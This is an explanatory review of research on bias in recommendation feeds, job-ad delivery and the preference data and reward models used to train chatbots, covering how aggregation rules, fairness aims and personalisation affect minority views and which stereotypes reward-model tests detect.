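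The experiments give only moderate support to the claim that haste increases bias. In the mixed sample, time pressure raised the own-group advantage by 1.7 points. Agan (2025) has since registered a rerun, also titled *Automating Automaticity*, with 1,600 white men in each of two experiments. She calculates that each experiment can reliably detect a difference of 2.1 points. The original experiments were smaller, so they could easily have missed or exaggerated an effect of this size. In one of the new experiments, the rushed group has only a minute, since nobody knows how short the time limit must be to make people choose automatically. The registration, last updated in July 2025, contains no results.

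### Facebook's feed and its friend suggestions

Agan and colleagues compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranked posts based mostly on quick reactions to earlier posts. People You May Know suggested new friends based on decisions that people presumably make with more care. In a survey of 300 Americans, users reported thinking more carefully about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to interact with.

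Research assistants interviewed 662 American Facebook users over video calls in which the users shared their screens. The assistants recorded the order of the first 60 posts and the apparent race of each person who had posted. The users rated those people's posts from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely wanted to see). If the feed ordered posts only by what users wanted to see, posts with equal ratings would have ranked equally high on average, whatever the author's race.

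Own-group posts ranked 1.19 places higher, out of 60, than out-group posts with the same rating. The feed followed users' ratings only loosely, so moving up a whole quartile in rating gained a post little more than one place. As a result, own-group posts in the lowest quartile, the ones users least wanted to see, ranked nearly as high as out-group posts in the next quartile up.

People You May Know showed no detectable bias among the 436 users whose suggestions the assistants recorded. The estimate rules out an own-group advantage of more than about 0.19 places.

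The results were similar in India, where the researchers defined groups by religion and interviewed 200 Hindu and Muslim users. Own-group posts ranked 1.11 places higher in News Feed, and those in the lowest quartile ranked about as high as out-group posts in the third quartile. The estimated own-group advantage in friend suggestions was only about a fifth of a place, but the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of 0.8 places, so the Indian audit is weak evidence that the suggestions were unbiased.

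The comparison cannot isolate the effect of haste, as Agan and colleagues acknowledge, because the two algorithms differ in many other ways. One ranks posts from people the user already knows, and the other ranks people the user might know. They probably use different data, and the researchers could not see the code for either. In interviews, users said how much they wanted to see each post, but how familiar each suggested friend was. A system that suggests familiar people could look unbiased by this measure even if it gave users few chances to meet anyone new.

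The users' ratings showed almost no preference for own-group posts, but users may have been hiding their prejudice, and the feed may have learned what they really wanted. Agan and colleagues reply that users did not know the study was about race. When the researchers asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, nobody mentioned race. To fake neutral ratings, users would also have had to keep a running count for each group across dozens of posts. The researchers add that users who were hiding prejudice would have done so in both audits, yet only News Feed appeared biased.

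The argument about guessing the purpose is fairly strong. The comparison with friend suggestions is weaker, because users reveal no prejudice by admitting that a person looks unfamiliar, so they have little reason to lie. People can also rate out-group friends generously out of habit, without counting anything. The audits make it likely, though not certain, that News Feed favoured own-group posts more than users wanted.

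Users' responses to a biased ranking can add to the bias. For 104 of the Americans, the assistants also recorded the last ten posts they had liked or commented on. Own-group members had written 44.7% of the ten posts these users rated highest, 50.5% of the first ten in their feeds, and 59.9% of the ten they had interacted with. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty" because the feed shows out-group posts less prominently and users then respond less to the ones they see. If the feed learns from those responses, the next ranking may be even more biased.

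### A later audit complicates the role of speed

Agan and colleagues published their Facebook audits in January 2023, so the audits cannot show how Facebook ranks posts today. The closest later audit seems to be *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). It examines X, formerly Twitter, and compares users' personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, instead of their race or religion.

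The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the values that each post expressed. They compared these with the values the users said they held, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, the ones that X's algorithm promoted tended to express values that the users held less strongly, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

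Speed alone does not explain this pattern well. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values, but the posts they replied to hardly did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replying takes longer than liking a post, but people often reply because they disagree. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so replying angrily to a post could bring a user more posts like it. The evidence on replies is thin, however. The researchers recorded only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies.

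This affects the remedy of comparing quick actions with slower ones. Agan and colleagues propose also using the difference to estimate what people would choose if they took even more time. That works only if the slower behaviour is closer to what users want. On X, treating replies as the more thoughtful signal could have made the problem worse.

### Who sees a job advertisement

Biased predictions can cost people more than an audience when the post is a job advertisement. Advertisers on Facebook choose a broad audience, and Meta's system decides which members of it see the advertisement. Each time someone opens the app, the advertisements aimed at that person compete in an automatic auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

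total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a haulage company bids $2 per click for truck drivers, and the model predicts a 3% chance that a certain man will click and a 2% chance that a certain woman will. Leaving quality aside, the advertisement is worth 6 cents in his auction and 4 cents in hers. If a rival advertisement is worth 5 cents in both, he sees the job and she doesn't. A difference of one percentage point decides whether she sees it, even if she has been looking for exactly this job and the model has underestimated her chance of clicking because few women clicked on similar advertisements.

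Real advertising campaigns have reached lopsided audiences. In an experiment described in AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, Facebook showed an advertisement for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women. The campaign group Global Witness ran job advertisements in six countries. Ekklesia reports that men were 90.9% of the people who saw the one for mechanics, and women were 78.6% of those who saw the one for preschool teachers. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later found such delivery discriminatory, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira.

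Figures like these do not show why ad delivery was lopsided. Men may be more likely to have a truck driver's licence, for example. A 2021 audit therefore compared pairs of jobs with the same requirements. One pair advertised delivery work for Domino's, where 98% of the drivers were men, and for Instacart, where more than half were women. Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to a larger share of men than the Instacart one in all three runs, VentureBeat reported, while LinkedIn showed no such difference. Qualifications could not explain the gap on Facebook, the researchers wrote in a passage quoted by The Intercept (2021).

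Price can also skew who sees an advertisement, even without any difference in predicted interest. Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied an advertisement for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral. Fewer women than men saw it, because many advertisers compete to reach young women, which raises the price of reaching them. A system that looks for the cheapest audience will then show the advertisement mostly to men. None of these audits measured how quickly people had clicked on earlier advertisements, so they can't show how much haste contributed.

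Meta now tries to correct the skew. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, it built a Variance Reduction System for housing advertisements, which it later voluntarily extended to job and credit advertisements. The system repeatedly compares the people who have seen an advertisement with the eligible audience, meaning everyone who could have seen it, and raises or lowers bids to bring the two closer. If the eligible audience is half men and half women but 60% of the showings go to women, the variance is 10 points, because 10% of the showings would have to move from women to men.

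Imana and colleagues tested this by running the same advertisement twice, once with the system and once without, on audiences with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. They switched the system on by labelling an advertisement as housing. The system reduced the variance by race, which was above 10 points in all 18 comparisons without it and below 10 in all 18 with it. Most of the advertisements had little gender skew to correct.

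The employment label reduced the skew much less than the housing label did. The researchers tested both on a hair product advertisement that they expected Facebook to show mostly to Black women. Without the correction, 60–65% of the showings went to Black users. The share fell to 43–44% with the housing label, close to the researchers' estimate of the 42% target, but only to 55–60% with the employment label. Meta has no legal duty to meet the housing targets for job advertisements, and the test suggests that it does not apply the same standard to them. However, the test used a hair product advertisement labelled as a job and measured only racial skew, so it does not show how much gender skew remains in real job advertisements.

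Under the correction, advertisements with the housing label reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons with the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement than before, so the system achieved equality partly by reducing exposure for both. The settlement permits this because it counts showings instead of people. Showing a job advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as balanced.

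Imana and colleagues found that splitting the budget between groups reached more people in every group, at a lower cost than Meta's system. It also lets advertisers address imbalances that Meta's system does not correct. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives the example of public-interest advertisers who want to reach Spanish speakers, whom the system does not treat as a group. But splitting a budget or auditing the result requires knowing who belongs to which group, and platforms often withhold this information. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Heidemann, 2024) shows that auditors who guess people's race can miss skew unless they correct for their errors.

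### Ranking by what people say they want

Agan and colleagues' other remedy for feeds is to use a small survey to correct everyone's ranking, much as Meta did for Facebook videos. The platform would not need to know anyone's race, because the correction would cover any kind of post that people click on less than they would like to.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) tested a simpler version of this idea with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

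The algorithm's selection expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the newest tweets and 0.24 more hostility towards the other political side. It also made people feel worse about that side, by 0.17. Participants liked the algorithm's tweets very slightly better overall, by 0.06, but liked its political tweets less than the newest political ones, by 0.18. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform, so it kept people reading political tweets they said they did not want.

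The researchers then simulated a feed based on the answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. The resulting feeds were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility fell because people saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

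Agan and colleagues found the opposite for race and religion, where users' ratings favoured their own group less than the feed did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may prefer their own political side deliberately as well as by reflex. Asking people what they want can remove a bias that appears only in their clicks, but it will preserve or strengthen one that also appears in their answers.

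The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had selected half of them for engagement. A larger pool might have contained more civil tweets from the other side that people would have been happy to read. The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing people's exposure to their own side. Nobody used either feed in daily life, so the experiment could not show whether people would come to enjoy it or stop using it.

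Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month field test of a different design, in which researchers gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic, and more to posts likely to start a constructive conversation. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. But the researchers decided what people should see less of, and users had no say beyond a weekly survey.

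## What happens to minority views when one model is trained on many people?

Even if a developer replaced hurried clicks with careful answers from thousands of people, a standard reward model would still reduce their disagreements to one score for each output. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that raters disagreed 37% of the time in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Much of that disagreement is probably random error, which averages out. The rest reflects differences in what people want, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that turning those differences into one set of scores amounts to holding a vote. A developer can hold this vote without choosing the voting rule or knowing that there is one.

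### Strong preferences count no more than weak ones

Suppose 60% of annotators value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. The average value is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. But if everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. The comparison data would be the same if the 40% had valued B at only 1.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons between answers teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. A low-income student may then never learn how she could afford college, even though mentioning the grant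 would have given most users only a little more to read.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the data leave out something that affects people's choices, such as their income, no method can always rank answers correctly by their average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also show that scores learned from pooled comparisons put the answers in the right order if annotators' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Advice about the Pell Grant doesn't meet this condition because opinions about it vary much more than opinions about most other advice.

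Inconsistent choices reveal a little about how strongly people hold their preferences. If the annotators in the first example followed the Bradley–Terry model, the majority would pick A only 73% of the time, the minority would almost always pick B, and A would win 44% of comparisons. But choices reveal less about strength as preferences get stronger. If the majority valued A at 5, they would pick it 99% of the time, and A would win about 60% of comparisons even though B would still have the higher average value, 4 against 3.

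Developers could collect more than a single choice from each annotator. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes also using the time each annotator takes, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better for them. But a fast answer can also be a reflex, so response times need careful interpretation. Another option is to ask each annotator for two comparisons. When annotators split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent, or each half may strongly prefer a different answer. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases, but two can under fairly mild conditions.

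Giving more weight to intense preferences is not always an improvement. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Annotators who knew that intensity counted would also have a reason to exaggerate.

### The voting rule hidden in the scores

The main result of Siththaranjan and colleagues is that training on pooled comparisons ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

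The proof uses the fact that, with the best-fitting scores, each option's predicted average win rate equals its average win rate in the data. Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments already contained this equality. A higher score also means a higher predicted win rate against any given set of rivals, so the option that wins more often on average must have the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every option any score.

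Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

B gets the highest score, although majorities prefer A to B and A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a known weakness of Borda count. If the developer removes C, B's average falls to 0.4 and A wins, even though nobody's preference between A and B has changed. C might just be B with a clumsy last sentence, and language models produce many such variants. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Engineers then have to define what counts as a close resemblance, and the guarantee assumes that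 people judge nearly identical answers nearly alike.

Borda count does not always favour the majority. Here it gives the 40% their first choice and the 60% their second, whereas a win for A would have given the 40% their last choice. The rule tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable. Critics object that it favours bland answers, and it offers little to a minority whose favourite answer most other people dislike.

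Small decisions about the data can change the rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace split votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. In the example, A would then win both of its contests outright and get the highest score, so this seemingly routine data cleaning would change the winner from the minority's choice to the majority's.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also change the result by lying. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.4, C's would rise to 0.5, and A would win with its unchanged 0.6.

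Real reward models can fail even when annotators are unanimous. The same parameters produce every score, so a change that improves the fit on common comparisons can worsen it on a rare one. Halpern and colleagues prove that a simple reward model, which adds up weighted features of each answer, can rank answer A below answer B even though every annotator prefers A.

Developers could deliberately adopt a different rule. Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot to give answers that no rival chatbot's answers would beat more than half the time. In the example, it would always give A. If majorities instead preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would give each answer some of the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that this method has the best possible guarantee on average value when developers see only anonymous comparisons. In the version of the proof that Halpern and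 colleagues present, RLHF's worst-case loss is at least about twice that of Nash learning when annotators choose very consistently. With only two answers, however, Nash learning still always gives the one the majority prefers.

### How a majority can take every answer

The scores are only an intermediate step, and the training that follows can turn a modest lead into near-total control. Slocum and colleagues analyse a chatbot that starts out equally likely to write either of two answers. If a share p of annotators prefers the first answer, then after ideal training the chatbot writes it with probability

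p^(1/β) / (p^(1/β) + (1 − p)^(1/β))

The parameter β measures how strongly the developer holds the chatbot to its starting point. With β at 1, the chatbot would give the answer preferred by an 80% majority 80% of the time. But developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the chatbot gives that majority's answer 99.9999% of the time, and at 0.01, it gives even a 51% majority's answer 98% of the time.

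Giving everyone the majority's answer is useful when the minority is mistaken. If 80% of annotators recognise the correct solution to a sum, the chatbot should still give that solution to every user. The practice is harder to defend when people ask about the best way to reduce inequality, an example Slocum and colleagues use.

One proposed method controls variety separately from closeness to the starting model. At one setting, the chatbot's answers are in proportion to the annotators' preferences, apart from the starting model's influence. In tests on a small open language model, the method increased variety with less loss of quality than the usual approach of making each word choice more random. Quality still fell at the more extreme settings, and the best results came from a compromise that still favoured the majority.

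### Three aims that people call fair

Developers who want to treat minorities fairly could mean at least three things:

- **Equal accuracy across groups:** the model predicts each group's choices correctly equally often.
- **Equal weight for each person:** everyone's preferences have the same influence on the result.
- **The best outcome for the worst-off group:** the least satisfied group ends up as satisfied as possible.

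Suppose 80 users belong to one group and 20 to another. Style X is worth 10 to each person in the larger group and 2 to each person in the smaller one. Style Y is worth 6 and 5, respectively. A developer who gives each person equal weight chooses X, because its average value is 8.4 and Y's is 5.8. A developer who wants the best outcome for the worst-off group chooses Y, because it gives that group 5 instead of 2. More data would not settle the disagreement, since both developers already know how much each person values each style.

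Equal accuracy has a different weakness, because a developer can achieve it by serving the majority worse. A model that is right 65% of the time for both groups passes the test, while one that is right 90% of the time for the majority and 70% for the minority fails it, even though it serves both groups better. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for unequal treatment to reward model training and proves a limit on how much inequality can remain. Part of that limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from the smallest group, so a group with 100 comparisons has ten times the statistical uncertainty of one with 10,000. Extra computing power cannot make up for the missing data.

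Equal weight can also mean that the chatbot gives each answer in proportion to how many people favour it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pursue this aim in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* and find that pairwise comparisons do not always show how many people favour each answer. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Both populations split evenly on every pair, yet A is the favourite of half the people in the first and of nobody in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate the range of group sizes that fits the data and choose answers so that each possible group gets a share.

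### Whom developers ask, and about what

A developer favours some people when choosing what data to collect, before fitting any scores. Stanford's *Whose?*, a chapter of the textbook by Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, gives the example of an assistant that learns to help scientists review papers. A senior professor with a light teaching load writes 800-word reviews, while an overworked postdoc writes 400-word ones. If the developer treats length as a sign of thoroughness and collects more data from the professor, the assistant learns the professor's style. The professor then uses it more and supplies still more data, while the postdoc stops using it.

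Methods that select the most informative comparisons can have a similar effect. They choose the comparisons that would most reduce the model's uncertainty, which may be about the complicated tastes of a group already well represented in the data. The chapter's alternative is stratified sampling, which sets a minimum amount of data for each group and selects the most informative comparisons only within groups. It takes more comparisons to reach the same overall accuracy, and the developer has to decide which groups to sample separately.

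Many datasets make it impossible to check whose views were overridden. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that PRISM, a large collection of conversations, had only one participant rate each conversation, so nobody can see where two people would have disagreed. The HelpSteer2 dataset contains combined scores with no record of who gave them.

*Whose Gold?* also analyses a dataset in which crowdworkers and experts judged the same 10,461 comparisons. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual answers but ranked the six language models that wrote them in the same order. That agreement offers limited reassurance, because a ranking of only six models has little room to change. A disturbance of the same size would change a ranking of ten models with a probability of 0.86. A developer who checks only the final ranking could conclude that the choice of judges hardly matters.

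### Scores that record disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model estimate a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the model learns an average μ and a spread σ, and predicts

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If A's average is 1 point higher and both spreads are 0.5, A should win 92% of the time. If both spreads are 2, it should win only 64% of the time. A large spread signals that something missing from the data, such as the annotator's identity, affects how people judge the answer.

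The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF. Anthropic had asked for the more helpful answer in one part of the data and the less harmful one in the other, and the researchers mixed the two without telling the model which was which. They measured the share of the variation in value that the answers themselves explained. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected the hidden conflict.

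The new method also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 25.1% of cases. A second version of the new method, which estimates a probability for each of several possible values, did so in 32.1% of cases when the researchers used its averages, but in 13.4% when they scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. This version's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

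The test involved two sets of instructions, so it gives little evidence of how well the method would detect a small social group. Scoring by the bottom of the range also steers a chatbot away from anything that some people strongly dislike. This is useful for blocking bomb-making instructions, but it would also rule out satire that half the users love. The range does not show who holds the low opinion, so a developer still has to find out whether it comes from a neglected minority or careless annotators.

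### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tested how well a single reward model predicts the choices of a minority. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with opposing preferences. When the groups were equally large, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 72% and 42%. Random guessing would have got half of the choices right, so the model predicted the minority's choices worse than chance.

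The proposed remedy starts by sorting annotators into groups without using demographic labels. It assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats until the groups settle. The chatbot's training then repeatedly checks which group is worst off and raises that group's reward.

In one test, GPT-4 preferred the resulting chatbot's answers to the original chatbot's 57.5% of the time when judging by the first group's preferences, and 60% of the time when judging by the second's. With a single reward model trained on the ten-to-one data, the figures were 55% and 45%. But the researchers seem to have trained their own method on equally large groups, so it is fairer to compare it with a single reward model trained on equal groups, which achieved 56% and 52%. Their method still scored 8 points higher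 for the second group and 1.5 points higher for the first.

Small groups remain a problem because their separate reward models have little data to learn from. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that with the method, the two groups approached parity only when the minority share reached about 20%. They propose using all the data to learn features that matter to everyone, and using each group's own data only to decide how much weight those features get.

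They tested this on maths problems with a simulated majority that liked short answers and a simulated minority that liked detailed explanations. They compared each method's answers with those of a chatbot trained with the groups' true preferences. When the minority made up 5% of the data, the new method's answers beat the chatbot's 25% of the time by the minority's standards, compared with 5% for the older method. When the minority made up 20%, the older method did better, at 32% against 23%. Sharing features therefore seems to help most when a group is too small to support its own model. Neither method came close to 50%, which would mean its answers were as good as the chatbot's.

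### A model for each person

A personalised reward model can score the same answer differently for people who want different things, because it receives information about the user, such as their earlier choices, along with the prompt and the answer. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found in *PAFO* that this often does not solve the minority's problem. They adapted two datasets so that some preferences were rare, then compared several methods on them. In Personal-LLM, the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences were least common. In DSP, it consisted of three types of user, each making up 5%. The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly.

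| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score for everyone | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| GPO (personalised) | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| P-RLHF (personalised) | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| Extra weight for minority data | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |

On Personal-LLM, GPO performed much worse for the minority than a model that ignored individual differences. Zhao and colleagues explain that training still sums errors over everyone, so common preferences dominate what the model learns. Giving minority data extra weight helped, but on DSP it lowered accuracy for the majority by 2 points compared with P-RLHF.

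The researchers' own method, PAFO, first trains a specialist model for each group. It then trains one combined model to reproduce the difference in scores that the relevant group's specialist would give for each comparison. Developers need to know people's groups only during training. The combined model outperformed P-RLHF for both groups in both datasets, so helping a minority need not harm the majority. Still, a 16-point gap remained on Personal-LLM. A specialist trained further on minority data reached 86.7% for that minority, which suggests the combined model lost much of what the specialist had learned.

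Personal models also need data about each person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reduces the amount needed by learning a few basic reward models from everybody, then representing each new person as a weighted mixture of them. Only the weights have to be learned for each new person, so a few comparisons can be enough. But the mixture can express only tastes that the basic models cover, and these models are learned from the same pooled data that underrepresents unusual people. In one dataset used to test *One Adapts to Any* (2026), new users supplied 50 comparisons each, more than most people would willingly give a chatbot. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on answers of equal general quality that differ only in how well they suit a particular user, and reports that leading models do poorly at picking the one that suits the user better.

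Halpern and colleagues warn, however, that better personalisation may narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold, and they note calls to limit it. Someone who always prefers answers that agree with her politics would train her own reward model to favour them, even if on reflection she would rather hear the other side. A shared chatbot would at least sometimes contradict her. It could also offer several answers that reflect different views and let her choose, another option in Halpern and colleagues' survey. Offering a choice requires no record of her past choices, but somebody still has to decide which views to include.

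## Which biases have tests of reward models found?

Besides overriding minority views, a reward model can acquire preferences that its developer didn't intend, such as a preference for sentences about men. These preferences can come from annotators' choices, the underlying language model, or the training method. A chatbot's users cannot see its reward model's scores, but anyone can download an open reward model and test it.

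The usual test keeps the prompt fixed, changes one attribute of the answer and compares the scores of the two versions. In WinoGender, a collection of such pairs, one prompt is "The technician told the customer that", and the answer is either "he could pay with cash" or "she could pay with cash". Only the pronoun differs, so it must explain any difference in scores. Because one pair is weak evidence, researchers run hundreds and count how often each version scores higher. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, ran 240 pairs through Skywork-8B, a widely used open reward model, and the female version scored higher only 27% of the time.

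They counted wins because each reward model has its own scale. The average gap between the male and female versions for an occupation was about 27 points in one model and 0.002 in another, but the first model's scores are spread over a much wider range, so the two gaps can't be compared directly.

### Stereotypes that cancel out in the total

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 open models and examined five of them closely. Sixteen of the 27 were ordinary reward models. The other 11 were language models that developers had trained directly on comparisons, and researchers can use such models to calculate a score for any answer.

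The test for stereotypes used a dataset called StereoSet. For example, a model scores both "He came here illegally" and "He is a legal citizen" as sentences that could follow "My professor is a Hispanic man". The table shows how often each of the five models gave the higher score to the sentence that contradicts the stereotype. A model with no tendency either way would do so 50% of the time.

| Model | All pairs | Race | Religion | Gender | Profession |
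|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 49% | 57% | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 47% | 56% | 56% | 37% | 39% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 46% | 54% | 54% | 33% | 39% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 45% | 50% | 58% | 36% | 40% |
| InternLM2-7B | 59% | 67% | 67% | 48% | 52% |

Skywork-8B is biased against stereotypes about race and religion and towards stereotypes about gender and profession. These biases nearly cancel out, so its total score looks almost perfectly neutral. But the bias against religious stereotypes does not help a woman who asks a chatbot for career advice.

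Of the 16 ordinary reward models, 12 clearly favoured gender stereotypes, 12 clearly favoured occupational ones, and none clearly opposed either. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven opposed it. The results for religion are less certain because they rest on only 78 pairs, and only InternLM2-7B's result differed reliably from 50%. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not gender or occupational ones. This is plausible, but they did not train any models to test it.

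Avoiding stereotypes can also make a model worse at recognising a relevant answer. Another test paired a stereotyped sentence that fitted the context with an irrelevant one, such as "The knee was bruised". Four of the five models chose the stereotyped sentence in 87–95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B chose the irrelevant sentence in 56% of pairs, and OffsetBias-8B, which its developers had trained on data meant to remove biases, did so in 69%. A chatbot trained to score well with such a model might learn to give irrelevant answers.

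Two tests of gender bias can also give different results for the same model. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between male and female pronouns in WinoGender, but in StereoSet it favoured gender stereotypes more than any of the other four models did. A model can treat "he" and "she" equally in a sentence about a technician and still favour a sentence that describes women as emotional. A developer who ran only WinoGender would probably conclude that ArmoRM-8B had no gender bias.

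### Does a better benchmark score mean less bias?

Developers often choose reward models by their results on RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two answers higher in chat, reasoning and safety. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared these results with their own for the 24 models with both. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

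RewardBench results correlated strongly (0.80) with accuracy on questions about safety, morals and ethics that had a designated right answer. They also correlated with avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender the correlation was −0.37, so higher-ranked models tended to favour gender stereotypes slightly more.

The gender correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and it mostly reflects a difference between the two types of model. The language models trained directly on comparisons had little gender bias and generally ranked lower, while ordinary reward models favoured gender stereotypes whatever their rank. Among the 13 ordinary reward models with a RewardBench result, the correlation was 0.18, which is too weak to show a trend in so few models.

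The correlation for race disappeared when the researchers compared only models built on the same family of language models. If a developer switches to a higher-ranked reward model and gets less racial bias, the reason may therefore be that the new model is built on a different family, rather than that it ranks higher.

### Low scores that came from the test

Some of the study's worst results came from the wording of its prompts. On one set of ethical questions, INF-ORM-70B, which had the highest RewardBench score in the study, chose the right answer only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The prompt was "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?", and the two possible replies were descriptions of situations, which don't naturally answer a yes-or-no question. When the prompt asked for a pleasant situation instead, the model's accuracy rose to 69%.

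A set of questions about everyday morality also had an unclear instruction, and about half of its pairs joined two unrelated stories instead of a good and a bad version of the same action. On properly matched pairs, INF-ORM-70B was right 39% of the time with the original wording and 99.6% of the time with a clearer instruction. Ghazaryan and Dönmez report these checks themselves and warn against reading differences on the two sets as differences in ethical judgement. Long posts from Reddit remained difficult under both wordings, so that weakness seems to be real.

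The bias tests are sensitive to wording too. With an added instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B scored the relevant sentence higher 87% of the time and no longer scored stereotypes lower overall. Skywork-8B scored the female version higher in 39% of WinoGender pairs instead of 27%. Running identical sentences in batches of a different size also changed 2–20% of WinoGender results, because some scores were almost equal. The leanings on gender, profession and race in StereoSet remained after the change of wording, which makes them more credible than small differences in WinoGender.

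### Whose opinions score highly?

Many questions people ask chatbots have no right answer, so a test can only show whose answers a reward model scores highly. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open models this way, using 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to a question. Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if they were a population's answers, and compared them with the real answers of 60 groups. A result of 1 means the two distributions match exactly, and 0 means they are as far apart as possible.

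How closely a model matched people's opinions depended mainly on the model. On a second dataset, of respondents from many countries, the models' match with everyone's combined opinions ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 on the American surveys and a high of 0.91 for income groups. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views less well.

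These rankings may partly reflect how much each group's members disagree with one another, so they do not prove that the models favour Southern opinions. If a model gives similar scores to all the answers to a question, the conversion produces an almost even split, which resembles a divided group more than a united one.

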